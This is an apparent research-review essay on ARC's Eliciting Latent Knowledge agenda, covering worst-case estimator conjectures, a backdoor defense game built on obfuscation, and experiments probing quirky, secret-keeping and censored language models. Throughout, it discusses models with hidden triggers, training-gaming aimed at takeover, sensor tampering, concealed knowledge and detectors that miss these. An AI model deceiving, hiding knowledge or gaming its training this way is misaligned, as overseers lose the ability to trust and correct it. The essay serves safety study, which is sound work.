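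The worst-case version of ELK includes tampering that no investigation would reveal. To handle that, people would have to refer to the diamond as a cause of what they observe. Christiano puts this case last, after explanations of pure computations and then of things people can observe and define. He has some ideas about why this approach should work but calls them "far from a complete story". ARC hasn't spent much time on them recently, because he expects finding explanations at all to be harder.

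One commenter thought the network was the wrong place to look, because even a complete account of it wouldn't settle whether an AI's behavior is aligned. That depends on what people meant, what they were mistaken about and how the behavior affects others. This is a fair point about alignment as a whole, but a weak objection to narrow ELK, which covers only questions like where a diamond is.

A more relevant objection, from another commenter, is that a mechanism that reliably detects something labeled "diamond" may be tracking diamonds, pictures of diamonds, or the habits of the people who wrote the labels. This commenter had trained a small probe to recognize whether statements about algebra were true. It did well on statements in one format, but its accuracy fell almost to chance when the same content was worded differently. The failure shows how easily a detector can pick up something other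 than what its label suggests, but it isn't evidence against ARC's theory, because the probe was not the kind of explanation ARC wants.

### What would settle it

The 2022 post describes a possible test in a small simulated world. A diamond sits on a pressure plate in view of two cameras, which report only the color of whatever is in front of them. A robot can push the diamond and rocks of various colors and weights. After 200 steps, a robber wakes up and tries to push the diamond off the edge. Researchers train a network to predict the sensor readings from the robot's actions.

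Training a model to spot fake scenes would probably work here, so a more informative version would use examples in which no robber appears. The detector would get an explanation of the network's forecasts in those examples, but no labels for the new cases. It would have to accept a plan in which the robot traps the robber and reject one in which the robot pushes diamond-colored rocks in front of the cameras and a rock of the right weight onto the plate.

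Success would show that researchers can use an explanation to tell whether the diamond is there, not just whether something is unusual. They could then add harder cases, such as a robber who also tampers with the cameras, or a rock that matches the diamond in weight and color. If the detector succeeded on those too, ARC could make a strong case that its approach still addresses the original question. A single failure would be harder to interpret, because the explanation might be poor.

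A clear negative result would be a network that plainly keeps track of the diamond even though no explanation of the network separates real safety from tampering. Explaining the network and eliciting its knowledge would then be different problems. If instead somebody found two clearly different mechanisms that no efficient procedure can tell apart, ARC would need another approach. It considered making the sensors so secure that faking their readings is harder than protecting the diamond. It also considered making them secure enough that no plan would fake the readings by accident, then looking for signs that the AI was deliberately trying to fake them. ARC disliked relying on secure sensors because the most capable AI would in a sense still want to tamper with them. Another option was to try to show that any AI capable of planning such tampering must understand what it is doing well enough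 for people to detect it.

Nobody can run the test with the robot yet. It requires an explanation of a trained network, and ARC doesn't have a satisfactory one even for the AlgZoo models.

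## Whether the worst-case standard survived the turn

ARC still wants a method that holds up against a model trying to defeat it, but its best algorithm for estimating a network's average output can be badly wrong about particular networks. In 2021 ARC would reject a strategy over one clear failure, so tolerating these errors seems to abandon the worst-case standard. Whether ARC can tolerate them and still get the method it wants depends on which requirements must hold in every case and which only on average.

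### What has to hold in every case

In 2021 ARC wanted one strategy *S* that works in every plausible case *w*, where a case includes how training has shaped the model's inner workings:

∃*S* ∀*w* Works(*S*, *w*).

ARC's newer conjectures are about an estimator G, which works if its squared error is no larger than that of random sampling with about the same computation. Let Err be G's squared error on a network with weights θ, and Samp the squared error of sampling. For each network architecture, the average-case version of the matching sampling principle, as ARC calls it, is

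∃G: average over random θ of Err(G, θ) ≤ average over random θ of Samp(θ).

This is much weaker than the 2021 statement. Suppose a tiny network has 20 bits of weights, so there are about a million possible networks, and a typical one outputs 0 and 1 equally often. Sampling with a million runs has an average squared error of 0.25 in a million. G could match that by being exactly right about every network but one, and wrong about that one by 0.5. For a large network, the same bound allows G to be wrong about an enormous number of networks. Since trained networks are a tiny share of all possible networks, G could be wrong about every one of them.

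The main version that ARC gave in 2025 covers every network, but supplies G with an explanation π about as long as θ:

∃G ∀θ ∃π: Err(G, θ, π) ≤ Samp(θ).

Even here, both sides are averages over random questions about the network. ARC can't require success on every question, because a question can contain an arbitrary program and π is fixed before anyone asks the question.

An explanation may also exist without anyone being able to find it. ARC therefore has a "train and explain" version, in which a training algorithm *T* turns a random seed *s* into weights and an explaining algorithm *E* turns the same seed into an explanation. *E* may take at most about as long as *T*:

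∃G ∀*T* ∃*E*: average over *s* of Err(G, *T*(*s*), *E*(*s*)) ≤ average over *s* of Samp(*T*(*s*)).

Averaging over seeds permits failures on rare training runs, but the statement still covers every network because *T* could ignore its seed and always produce the same awkward one. The order in which *T* and *E* are chosen matters more. In 2021, a single strategy had to handle every case, whereas here *E* is chosen after *T* and can differ for each training algorithm. Developers would need something stronger, a general method for turning any *T* into a suitable *E*.

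ARC sometimes uses worst-case language about the inputs to a single model. In a 2025 talk, *Low Probability Estimation*, Jacob Hilton explained that ARC cares about very rare failures because they can become common when the inputs change. Hilton's example is a model that behaves well until it concludes that the year is 2032. If testers only changed the dates on some newspaper articles, a capable model might notice other details that don't fit. They would do better to randomize the details they are unsure of, such as the president's name, and estimate how often the model would misbehave across all the combinations. At least one combination might convince the model, and the testers wouldn't need to know which one.

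Some triggers are impractical to produce. ARC imagines a model that causes a catastrophe when it sees the factors of a particular very large number. ARC wants to be able to train this behavior away without knowing the factors.

### Evidence that the standard survived

ARC's stated aims are evidence that the worst-case standard survived the turn. In 2022, ARC looked for exotic counterexamples to its hope about distinguishing mechanisms because it wanted a worst-case solution. In 2024, it wrote that heuristic explanations can work in the worst case only if every possible behavior has an explanation, and that a counterexample could be an obstacle. The 2025 conjecture has roughly the same form, ∀θ ∃π (for every θ, there exists a π).

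The 2026 plan is better evidence that the standard survived, because the plan seems to need it. ARC wants to estimate how often a model would cause a catastrophe and then train the model until the estimate is acceptably small. Training can lower the estimate by making the model safer, but also by finding a network whose danger the estimator misses. Even if such networks are rare, training that rewards a low estimate may find one. This is why ARC says it needs an "adversarially robust estimator".

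Buck Shlegeris objected in 2021 that gradient descent doesn't search for dangerous models, so the existence of a few is weak evidence of risk. This objection is weaker once the estimate is part of the loss, because gradient descent then searches for models that the estimator rates as safe, whether or not they are safe.

The same problem affects the choice of questions. ARC's simplest training scheme also searches for the inputs on which a catastrophe is most likely, but the matching sampling principle implies accuracy only on questions that nobody has selected to be hard. Christiano's newer scheme allows extra advice for very specific questions. That might be enough, but ARC has not yet shown that it is for a trained network.

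In the comments under *Returning to ARC*, Christiano says ARC's methods would likely work even if reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding what they do, reliably produced training-gaming. A model that games its training does whatever it expects training to reward and can behave perfectly on every training input, so a loss based only on behavior can't distinguish it from a well-intentioned model. ARC hopes to add to the loss a prediction of what the model would do on other inputs. Christiano would still test the algorithm on paper against the kinds of case a breaker would have proposed in 2021, including a model trying to get a low loss and one that seeks a low loss as a step towards taking over.

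Christiano contrasts this with methods that work only if researchers can improve how models generalize by adjusting their training. He guesses there is a 20–30% chance that existing methods of alignment and control will break down before AI is broadly superhuman, and sees ARC's approach as a backup in case they do. A backup that relied on models generalizing well would be of little use in that case. So he has a reason to keep the worst-case standard, even though he thinks most alignment work should be scientific study of the methods people already use.

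### Evidence that it changed

The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) results are weaker than its aims. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* covers only problems with random parameters, not learned or worst-case ones. The same is true of ARC's algorithm for random multilayer perceptrons.

The work on a network with one wide hidden layer goes further. Its first-layer weights *W* are random, but ARC wants to allow any final-layer weights *v*:

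∀*v*: average over *W* of the estimator's error ≤ average over *W* of sampling's error.

This is a worst-case requirement, but it applies to only one layer of a very simple network. ARC's solution was still incomplete in 2025, and the part it had worked out requires the hidden layer to have more neurons than the number of samples the estimator is compared against.

ARC also now judges its progress by using proofs or experiments to compare its estimates with sampling. Entries to its 2022 contest had to survive the counterexamples ARC had already published. In the 2026 White-Box Estimation Challenge, ARC instead asks entrants to improve on its algorithms for random networks. An algorithm can do well in this challenge even if someone could choose weights that defeat it.

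Judging work by theorems doesn't in itself lower the standard. ARC had wanted the builder–breaker game to play the role that proof plays in other fields. A theorem about all networks would be more convincing than a failure to think of a counterexample, but the theorems ARC is closest to proving are about averages.

ARC has also loosened its limit on computation. In 2021 it ideally wanted the extra computation to shrink as a share of the total as models grew. In the train-and-explain version, the explaining algorithm can take about as long as training itself, which could double the total computation. ARC considers that a small sacrifice for avoiding a catastrophe.

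Christiano's 2026 remark that the agenda doesn't guarantee the alignment of all future AI systems is weaker evidence that the standard changed. He was discussing an AI that builds other AIs, and said the agenda is meant to show how to align systems in the current paradigm. The 2021 problem statement was also about a given model trained by gradient descent, and included no guarantee that any AI this model built would be honest.

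### When a hidden trigger can be detected

A backdoor is a change to a model that makes it behave differently when an input contains a secret trigger. Deceptive alignment is similar, but the trigger is an opportunity to misbehave. Hilton (2024) explains in *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment* that current training methods are good at improving average behavior but give no good worst-case guarantee.

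Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, studied backdoors through a game with exact rules:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function *f* from some class of functions that answer 0 or 1.
2. A random draw from the distribution determines the trigger *t*.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function *f′* from the same class. It must disagree with *f* on *t*, but on no more than a share *ε* of inputs overall.
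4. The defender receives either *f* and a random input, or *f′* and the trigger, and has to tell which. The defender can read the function's full description.

The defender's method has to succeed for every distribution and every *f*, and against the best *f′* for each trigger, but only on average over triggers. Defense is possible only because the trigger is random. If the attacker could choose the trigger, they could take two functions that disagree on one input and call either of them the original.

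With unlimited computation, the defender can win with high confidence exactly when *ε* is much smaller than 1/*d*. Here *d* is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs on which the class can produce every possible pattern of answers. For neural networks, *d* is similar to the number of parameters.

To win, the defender collects the function's answers on a random set of inputs, learns a new function from them, and repeats this many times. If most of the new functions disagree with the given one about the suspicious input, the defender reports a backdoor. Suppose *d* is 1,000 and *ε* is one in a million. Each set can then contain about 200,000 inputs and still have at least an 80% chance of missing every input on which *f* and *f′* differ. A function learned from that many answers is wrong at most 0.5% of the time, and the defender wins at least about 98.5% of games. If *ε* were one in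 a thousand, any set small enough to miss the altered inputs would be too small to learn from.

This method can take exponential time. Christiano and colleagues show that an efficient defense exists for any class of functions that can be learned efficiently. But under two standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defender does noticeably better than guessing for the class of all circuits of reasonable size, which can express roughly what neural networks can. The first assumption is that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. The second is that programs can be efficiently scrambled so that no efficient test can tell apart the scrambled versions of two programs with the same behavior (indistinguishability obfuscation).

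In the proof, *f* is a scrambled program that uses a secret key to produce random-looking answers. To make *f′*, the attacker removes the part of the key needed to work out the answer at *t*, writes the opposite answer into the program, and scrambles the result. The proof compares both with a third program, made like *f′* but with the correct answer written in. This third program behaves exactly like *f*, so the scrambling makes the two look alike. It also looks like *f′*, because nobody can tell from the remaining key which answer at *t* is correct. The defender therefore can't tell *f* from *f′*.

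The Alignment Research Center's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* describes this as "modeling the training process as an adversary" but is cautious about the comparison. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a precise construction, though it could produce a network that is obfuscated in a looser sense, as most networks already are to the people who study them. The encouraging result may not carry over either, because a deceptive model's trigger would depend on its reasoning rather than on chance, and learning a replacement might reproduce the deception.

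ARC is more hopeful about defenses that examine how a function reaches its answer. A decision tree, for example, asks a series of yes-or-no questions about an input. When all inputs are equally likely, a backdoor that affects very few of them requires a long series of questions in either the original tree or the altered one. In a tree with 1,000 endpoints, at most about one input in a million needs 30 questions. The defender can count the questions and reject an input that needs too many.

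This is harder for logical formulas. The natural test of looking for an input that gives some part of the formula an unusual combination of values can miss a backdoor. Thomas Read found a formula that has a backdoor on a single input, even though each of its parts receives every combination of values at least one time in eight.

### Watching the training

The defender in the proof could easily find the backdoor if it had the attacker's original key. ARC hopes that a record of training can play a similar role for a neural network, so it plans to build up π during training as well as inspect the finished weights.

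ARC gives a simple case in which watching training helps. Suppose a training algorithm tries a huge number of random networks and keeps one whose average output is unusually high. An estimator that treats the network as random will underestimate this average, and there may be no short proof from the finished weights that the network is unusual. Somebody who watched the search knows that it selected for a high average and can include this in π.

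The estimator then has to trust π. ARC accepts this because a solution to the train-and-explain version would guarantee accurate estimates, on average over training runs, even if the estimator couldn't check π. In cases like this one, the explaining algorithm also has no short way to prove what it observed. If the estimator had to verify the advice, ARC would multiply its allowed running time by the length of θ. For a network with a trillion parameters, that would be about a trillion times as long, which ARC doesn't expect to be feasible.

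Watching the model learn is also supposed to ensure that the estimator has all the information the model has. ARC imagines a model that learns that certain chemicals improve refrigerators but destroy the ozone layer. If π gains this fact when the model does, the estimate can include harm that no human would have foreseen. This is close to the original aim of ELK, although the fact would affect an estimate instead of appearing in an answer.

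### A narrower standard or an attainable one

Relying on access to training is not obviously a retreat from ARC's 2021 standard. The builder was always proposing a training strategy, and the formal problem allowed a new model as long as training it took about as many resources as training the old one. Under its assumptions, the backdoor theorem rules out an efficient detector that works for every circuit using only the finished circuit, but ARC had never required a strategy to work without access to training.

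However, the assumption excludes some models. A developer who downloads a network may have no record of how it was trained. And if a training run copies in a scrambled program from elsewhere, a developer who watches the run sees only the copying. The train-and-explain conjecture could still be true in that case, because some explaining algorithm has the secret key written into it, but nobody would know which one. The conjecture could therefore hold for every training algorithm without giving developers a method that works for every model.

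Watching training seems to make the worst-case standard easier to meet for a developer who controls the whole process, without reducing the range of models the method has to handle. It helps only if the record of training contains the necessary structure and an efficient algorithm can extract it. ARC has not shown either for a realistic network.

ARC also needs a way to get from random networks to structured ones. It suggests building an estimator for networks that a computer can't quickly rebuild from a much shorter description. Any other network has such a description, which would serve as π, and ARC would apply the same estimator to π. ARC hopes that whatever misleads the estimator also makes a shorter description possible. If so, the average-case results are steps towards the worst case. ARC doesn't know whether an algorithm could learn the shorter description alongside the network.

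The Alignment Research Center (ARC) suggests changing the backdoor game to give the defender a record of the attacker's computation, which would be one way to test how much watching the attacker matters. If an efficient defender could then win for all circuits of reasonable size, the worst-case standard would look much more attainable. If somebody proved that an attacker can win even while being watched, ARC would have to limit which training processes count, and the standard would be narrower.

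The game has a random trigger, so it can't settle the question for neural networks. To settle it, ARC would need an estimator that stays accurate on networks trained to make its estimate low, including networks with hidden triggers that sampling would miss. A general proof would be much stronger than a series of successful experiments, since the next training run might expose an error that earlier runs hadn't.

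ARC's choices would show whether it still holds to the worst-case standard. Suppose it had an estimator that worked on every network anyone had trained, but somebody described a plausible training run that would defeat it. In 2021 ARC would have kept looking for a solution. If it now accepted the estimator as a solution, it would have given up the standard. ARC hasn't faced that choice, because it has no such estimator yet.

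## What experiments on eliciting knowledge show without the worst-case standard

Since 2022, researchers outside ARC have worked on ELK without requiring a method that never fails. They measure how often a method recovers a real model's latent knowledge and count an imperfect method as progress. Their work pursues ARC's goal without its worst-case standard, if the two can be separated.

### Searching for truth without labels

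Contrast-consistent search, which Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tries to do without the human labels that can mislead a reporter:

1. Turn each claim into two prompts, one that answers "yes" to it and one that answers "no". Record the model's activations for each, which are the numbers it computes on the way to its output.
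2. Subtract the average of the "yes" group from each "yes" prompt's activations, and do the same for "no", so that the word itself doesn't separate the two groups.
3. Train a linear probe, which turns a weighted sum of the activations into a probability. If it gives *p* for the "yes" version and *q* for the "no" version, training minimizes (*p* + *q* − 1)² + min(*p*, *q*)².

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a claim and its denial. The second term stops the probe from always answering 0.5. A probe that gives 0.5 and 0.5 has a loss of 0.25, while one that gives 0.95 and 0.05 has a loss of 0.0025.

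Truth has a low loss, but so does any other property that flips when a claim is negated, including whether some person believes the claim. ARC found the same problem with consistency checks, because a human simulator's answers are also consistent.

*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) recounts that contrast-consistent search did better than simply asking the model on ten varied datasets. But the problem soon appeared in practice. In 2023, Farquhar and colleagues showed that if the prompt includes a character's opinion, its probe may track whether a claim agrees with the character instead of whether it is true.

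Later methods that use consistency have been much more successful. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes training a model on its own labels, chosen to be consistent with each other. On tests of common misconceptions and school mathematics, this worked as well as training on correct labels. A version of Claude 4 Sonnet trained without human labels also scored about as well on average as one trained on the labels Anthropic normally uses, though it was worse at math and code.

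Canavan and colleagues suspected that such tests were too easy, because truth was usually the most prominent difference between the answers. They took math problems with one right and one wrong solution, and added a character who agreed with one of the two at random. This lowered most methods' accuracy by more than ten percentage points. Adding extra punctuation to one solution usually lowered accuracy by less than five points, and changing its tense by less than two. When they asked whether political statements were accurate, all but one family of methods produced labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy.

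They also tried to detect malicious computer commands after training on examples that were all or nearly all safe. This resembles the vault, where people can collect many honest scenes but few or no examples of tampering. They measured success by AUROC, the chance that a method scores a random malicious example as more suspicious than a random safe one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Only one method scored above 0.75, a probe trained on simple comparisons of numbers. It reached 0.87 on a model with 70 billion parameters but 0.67 on one with 8 billion.

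A probe that follows the character's opinion is a small-scale example of a human simulator. The researchers could see it fail because they had the correct answers. In the situations these methods are meant for, nobody would have those answers, so the failure could go unnoticed.

### Alice and Bob

A benchmark that Fabien Roger and colleagues created in 2023 is closer to the SmartVault. One of those colleagues, Buck Shlegeris, had criticized worst-case reasoning two years earlier. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) describes the benchmark, which includes generated stories, each with a question about what happened, the true answer and a measurement that can be wrong. Researchers train a classifier on cases where the measurement is known to be right, then test whether it can detect false measurements.

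A failure in this design is ambiguous. Nobody had taught the models the true answers, so a classifier might miss a false measurement because the model had never learned the truth.

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to follow a faulty rule when it contained "Bob". Under one such rule, a sum counts as correct only if its first digit is one too high, and under another, a review counts as positive if it contains any of 2,000 positive words. They trained a "quirky" model for each combination of eight base models and 12 sets of questions, 96 in total.

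The researchers then trained probes on Alice's questions. The model answers these correctly, so a probe could learn to detect either the right answer or the model's answer, just as ARC's reporter could learn to translate or to simulate. The probe's results on Bob's questions show which one it learned. In the hardest test, the researchers trained a probe on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and applied it to the hardest quarter of Bob's.

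They scored each probe by how much of the gap between untruthful and truthful answers it closed:

recovery = (AUROC of the probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

A probe trained on Bob's answers sets the floor, which averaged 0.53, and a probe trained on correct answers in Alice's contexts sets the ceiling, which averaged 0.87. The best method scored 0.79, recovering about 75% of the gap between them. The paper's higher figure of 89% is correct, but it does not cover generalization from easy questions to harder ones.

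Contrast-consistent search recovered 54% in the hardest test, but only 15% when trained on all the questions, including those people supposedly can't label. This is awkward for the method, which does without labels so that it can use such questions.

The good results depend on which layer of the network the probe reads. Middle layers usually represented the right answer even when the model was about to give Bob's, whereas probes on later layers sometimes just predicted the output. The researchers chose a layer using only the training questions, so the test answers did not influence the choice. When they adjusted all of a model's weights instead of making a small addition to them, the best method's recovery fell from 76% to 69% on the models they compared. Some of the success may therefore come from the light training, which could leave the original knowledge mostly intact.

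### Detectors that noticed the name

Mallen and colleagues also tested anomaly detection. They recorded the outputs of probes at every layer on Alice's easy questions, calculated the typical pattern, and measured how far each new case was from it. The best detectors, fitted without any examples of Bob, separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of 0.95.

This test is much simpler than ARC's algorithm. It measures whether the numbers inside the network look unusual, without explaining how they produce the output. EleutherAI, which created the quirky models, later pointed out that a detector could get a perfect score by checking which name was in the prompt.

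The researchers therefore replaced the two names with two groups of names and tested the detectors on names missing from the trusted examples. With Mistral 7B, a small language model, the best average AUROC fell to 0.87. A detector that could also study the whole set of test cases, without being told which were anomalous, reached 0.94. Using such a detector makes sense if people can collect suspicious cases and review them later, but not if the first one could be catastrophic.

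The results were less consistent when Johnston and colleagues added a second model, Llama 3.1 8B. The table gives the average AUROC over the detectors they tried on four of the tasks.

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Squaring numbers | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Adding numbers | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Judging a city's population | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Judging whether a review is positive | 0.49 | 0.53 |

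No detector worked across all models and tasks. On some tasks, Llama had barely learned to behave differently for Bob, so there was little to detect. But it had learned Bob's rules for populations and reviews, and the detectors still did little better than guessing on those tasks.

Combining several detectors might not help much, because most detectors that examined activations succeeded and failed on the same tasks. Detectors that estimated how much each part of the network contributed to the answer were more independent, but worse overall. Johnston and colleagues think such methods might be useful where mistakes do little harm. Their results show that a model can produce an output for an unusual reason without leaving an obvious statistical trace, but they do not test ARC's theory, because none of the detectors used an explanation of the model.

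### Facts that models are trained to hide

Quirky models follow a faulty rule but are not instructed to keep the truth secret. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a model to give hints about a secret word without stating it. A larger follow-up study, *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), added a model that follows a hidden instruction and one that has information about the user's gender but denies having it.

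A second, weaker AI then had to guess each secret. Methods that used only the model's inputs and outputs succeeded more than 90% of the time for the hidden instruction and the user's gender. Methods that examined the model's internals helped less. In an earlier draft, they had seemed very effective for the secret word, but only because narrow training had left traces of the secret throughout the model's activations. The effect disappeared once the researchers mixed ten times as much ordinary conversation into the training data.

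In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) studied Chinese models censored by their developers, to avoid relying on secrets planted for an experiment. These models often refuse to answer, or answer falsely, when asked about subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. They occasionally answer correctly, which suggests that they know the facts.

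The researchers chose 90 test questions that one of these models tended to answer badly and collected more than 1,500 relevant facts from an uncensored model. They then tried to get two censored models to state those facts. One approach trained a model on general examples of honesty unrelated to the censored subjects. After this training, the smaller model stated 73% of the facts over ten answers to each question, up from 26%. The training contained none of the facts, so the model must have known them already.

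The censored models were also good at recognizing their own false answers. When the researchers presented an answer as another model's work and asked whether it was accurate, the censored models judged it nearly as well as the uncensored model did. Asking for a confession was less reliable, and the smaller model confessed more often after truthful answers than after false ones.

Some of the methods may have worked by disrupting the censorship rather than by making the model honest. Training on ordinary conversations also helped, as did showing a model example conversations unrelated to truthfulness. Two of the simpler methods also worked on much larger models, including DeepSeek-R1, but no method removed every falsehood.

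For most uses this is a strong result, because the researchers did not design the dishonesty and the facts came from the model. It is still an easy case of ELK, because nobody has to translate between two ways of representing the world. The models learned these facts from human writing and can already state them in human language.

### Readers trained on a model's activations

The closest thing to ARC's reporter is an activation oracle. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) train a copy of a language model to answer ordinary questions about activations taken from the original. In about a million training examples, the oracle answers questions about instructions the original model received, answers yes-or-no questions about a text, or predicts the words just before or after the activations.

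Karvonen and colleagues then tested oracles on the secret-keeping models, whose activations were not in the oracles' training data. The oracles identified the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that examined the network's internals. They identified the hidden instruction 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best earlier method of that kind. So an oracle trained on easy questions with known answers can sometimes find a fact that the model refuses to reveal.

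ARC's worry about reporters applies here too, since every training question has an answer that somebody could work out from the text. An oracle might learn to answer as a well-informed reader of the text would, and use the model's own information only where that reader would agree. Finding the secrets is evidence against the simplest version of this possibility, because the text did not contain them. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) warns that further training can also give an oracle blind spots for the information it is supposed to reveal.

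Natural language autoencoders don't need known answers. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two models together. One describes an activation in words, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that description. Training minimizes the average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖², the squared distance between the original activation *h* and the rebuilt version *ĥ*.

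Anthropic used this method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it. An early version had answered an English message in Russian, and the descriptions suggested that it represented the user as a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training data that paired prompts translated into English with untranslated replies. The descriptions also contain false details, such as a king who isn't mentioned in the text, so the researchers look for recurring themes and check them by other means.

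They also wanted to find out when Claude represents a conversation as a test without saying so. A model's beliefs are not directly observable, so the researchers had no correct answers to compare the descriptions against. They instead checked whether the descriptions mentioned testing more often in conversations that were tests, and less often when they made a test more realistic, and found that both were true. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes asking an activation oracle the same question directly.

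A low training loss is weak evidence that the descriptions are true. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports an experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, a small model. The describing model normally starts by learning from another AI's summaries of the text. The experimenters trained one version this way and another on summaries written to be false. After full training, the first version's descriptions accounted for 70% of the variation in the activations and the second's for 68%. But only 7.6% of the first version's claims and 0.7% of the second's fitted the text.

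Like ARC's two reporters, these versions score almost the same, but one is much less truthful. The experiment used a small model and a fifth of the usual data, and Anthropic's own version did much better, with 64% of its claims about a text's theme fitting the text. But Anthropic's version rebuilt the activations less accurately, so in both cases how accurately a version rebuilds activations doesn't reliably show how truthful it is.

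### Whether existing models pose hard cases

In November 2022 Christiano wrote in the Alignment Research Center's post on anomaly detection that existing models "don't pose hard instances of ELK". He was enthusiastic about experiments but thought they should focus on anomalies, which were already hard to detect in existing models. For example, he suggested studying stories in which a character gets a fact wrong. The model may write the wrong answer because it doesn't know the fact, or because it represents the character as not knowing. A detector given only cases of the first kind should flag the second kind as anomalous.

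According to ARC's 2021 account, a case of ELK is hard when people can't tell that the labels are wrong, when the model's concepts don't match human ones, and when the human simulator is easier to learn than the direct translator. Most of these experiments have none of the three features. Alice's answers are correct, the censored facts are in encyclopedias, and the models learned their concepts from human writing.

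Better models alone will not fix this. Mallen and colleagues note that experiments on questions that human experts cannot answer are impractical, because there would be no correct answers to score against. Researchers can imitate such questions by hiding answers they have, as all these studies do, but they then have to assume that a method that works when the answers are hidden also works when nobody has them.

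People who prefer experiments can reply that the worst-case approach also depends on an assumption, since the breaker's bad reporters are imaginary and only experiments can show how often training produces them. In experiments so far, simple probes have often found the truth in a model's internal representations, even when the model outputs something else. Mallen and colleagues add that a method can be useful without being more accurate than other sources, as long as it makes different mistakes. If two checks each miss 10% of tampering and their mistakes are independent, only 1% gets past both. The SmartVault's search for plans that look good would weaken this protection.

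This reply is a good reason to run the experiments, but not all of their results are reassuring. Recovery in the quirky models improved with the capability of the base model, which suggests that ELK might get easier as models improve. However, anomaly detection got worse on the more capable of the two models Johnston and colleagues compared. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but anyone relying on experiments needs to know whether anomaly detection gets worse as models become more capable.

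Christiano's remark is weaker now in one way, because models have improved a lot since he made it. In 2022 it was reasonable to assume that people could check nearly anything a language model knew, but that is less true now. For example, researchers have a practical reason to ask whether Claude represents a conversation as a test, and they cannot verify the answer. But this question is about the model itself, so it falls outside narrow ELK.

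Christiano's point still holds for ontology mismatch. No model in these studies represents the fact in question in terms that people don't share, so even a perfect score would be little evidence about the worst case. Failures are more informative. If a method follows a character's opinion on school mathematics, where truth should be easy to find, its users have little reason to trust it when the model knows something they don't.
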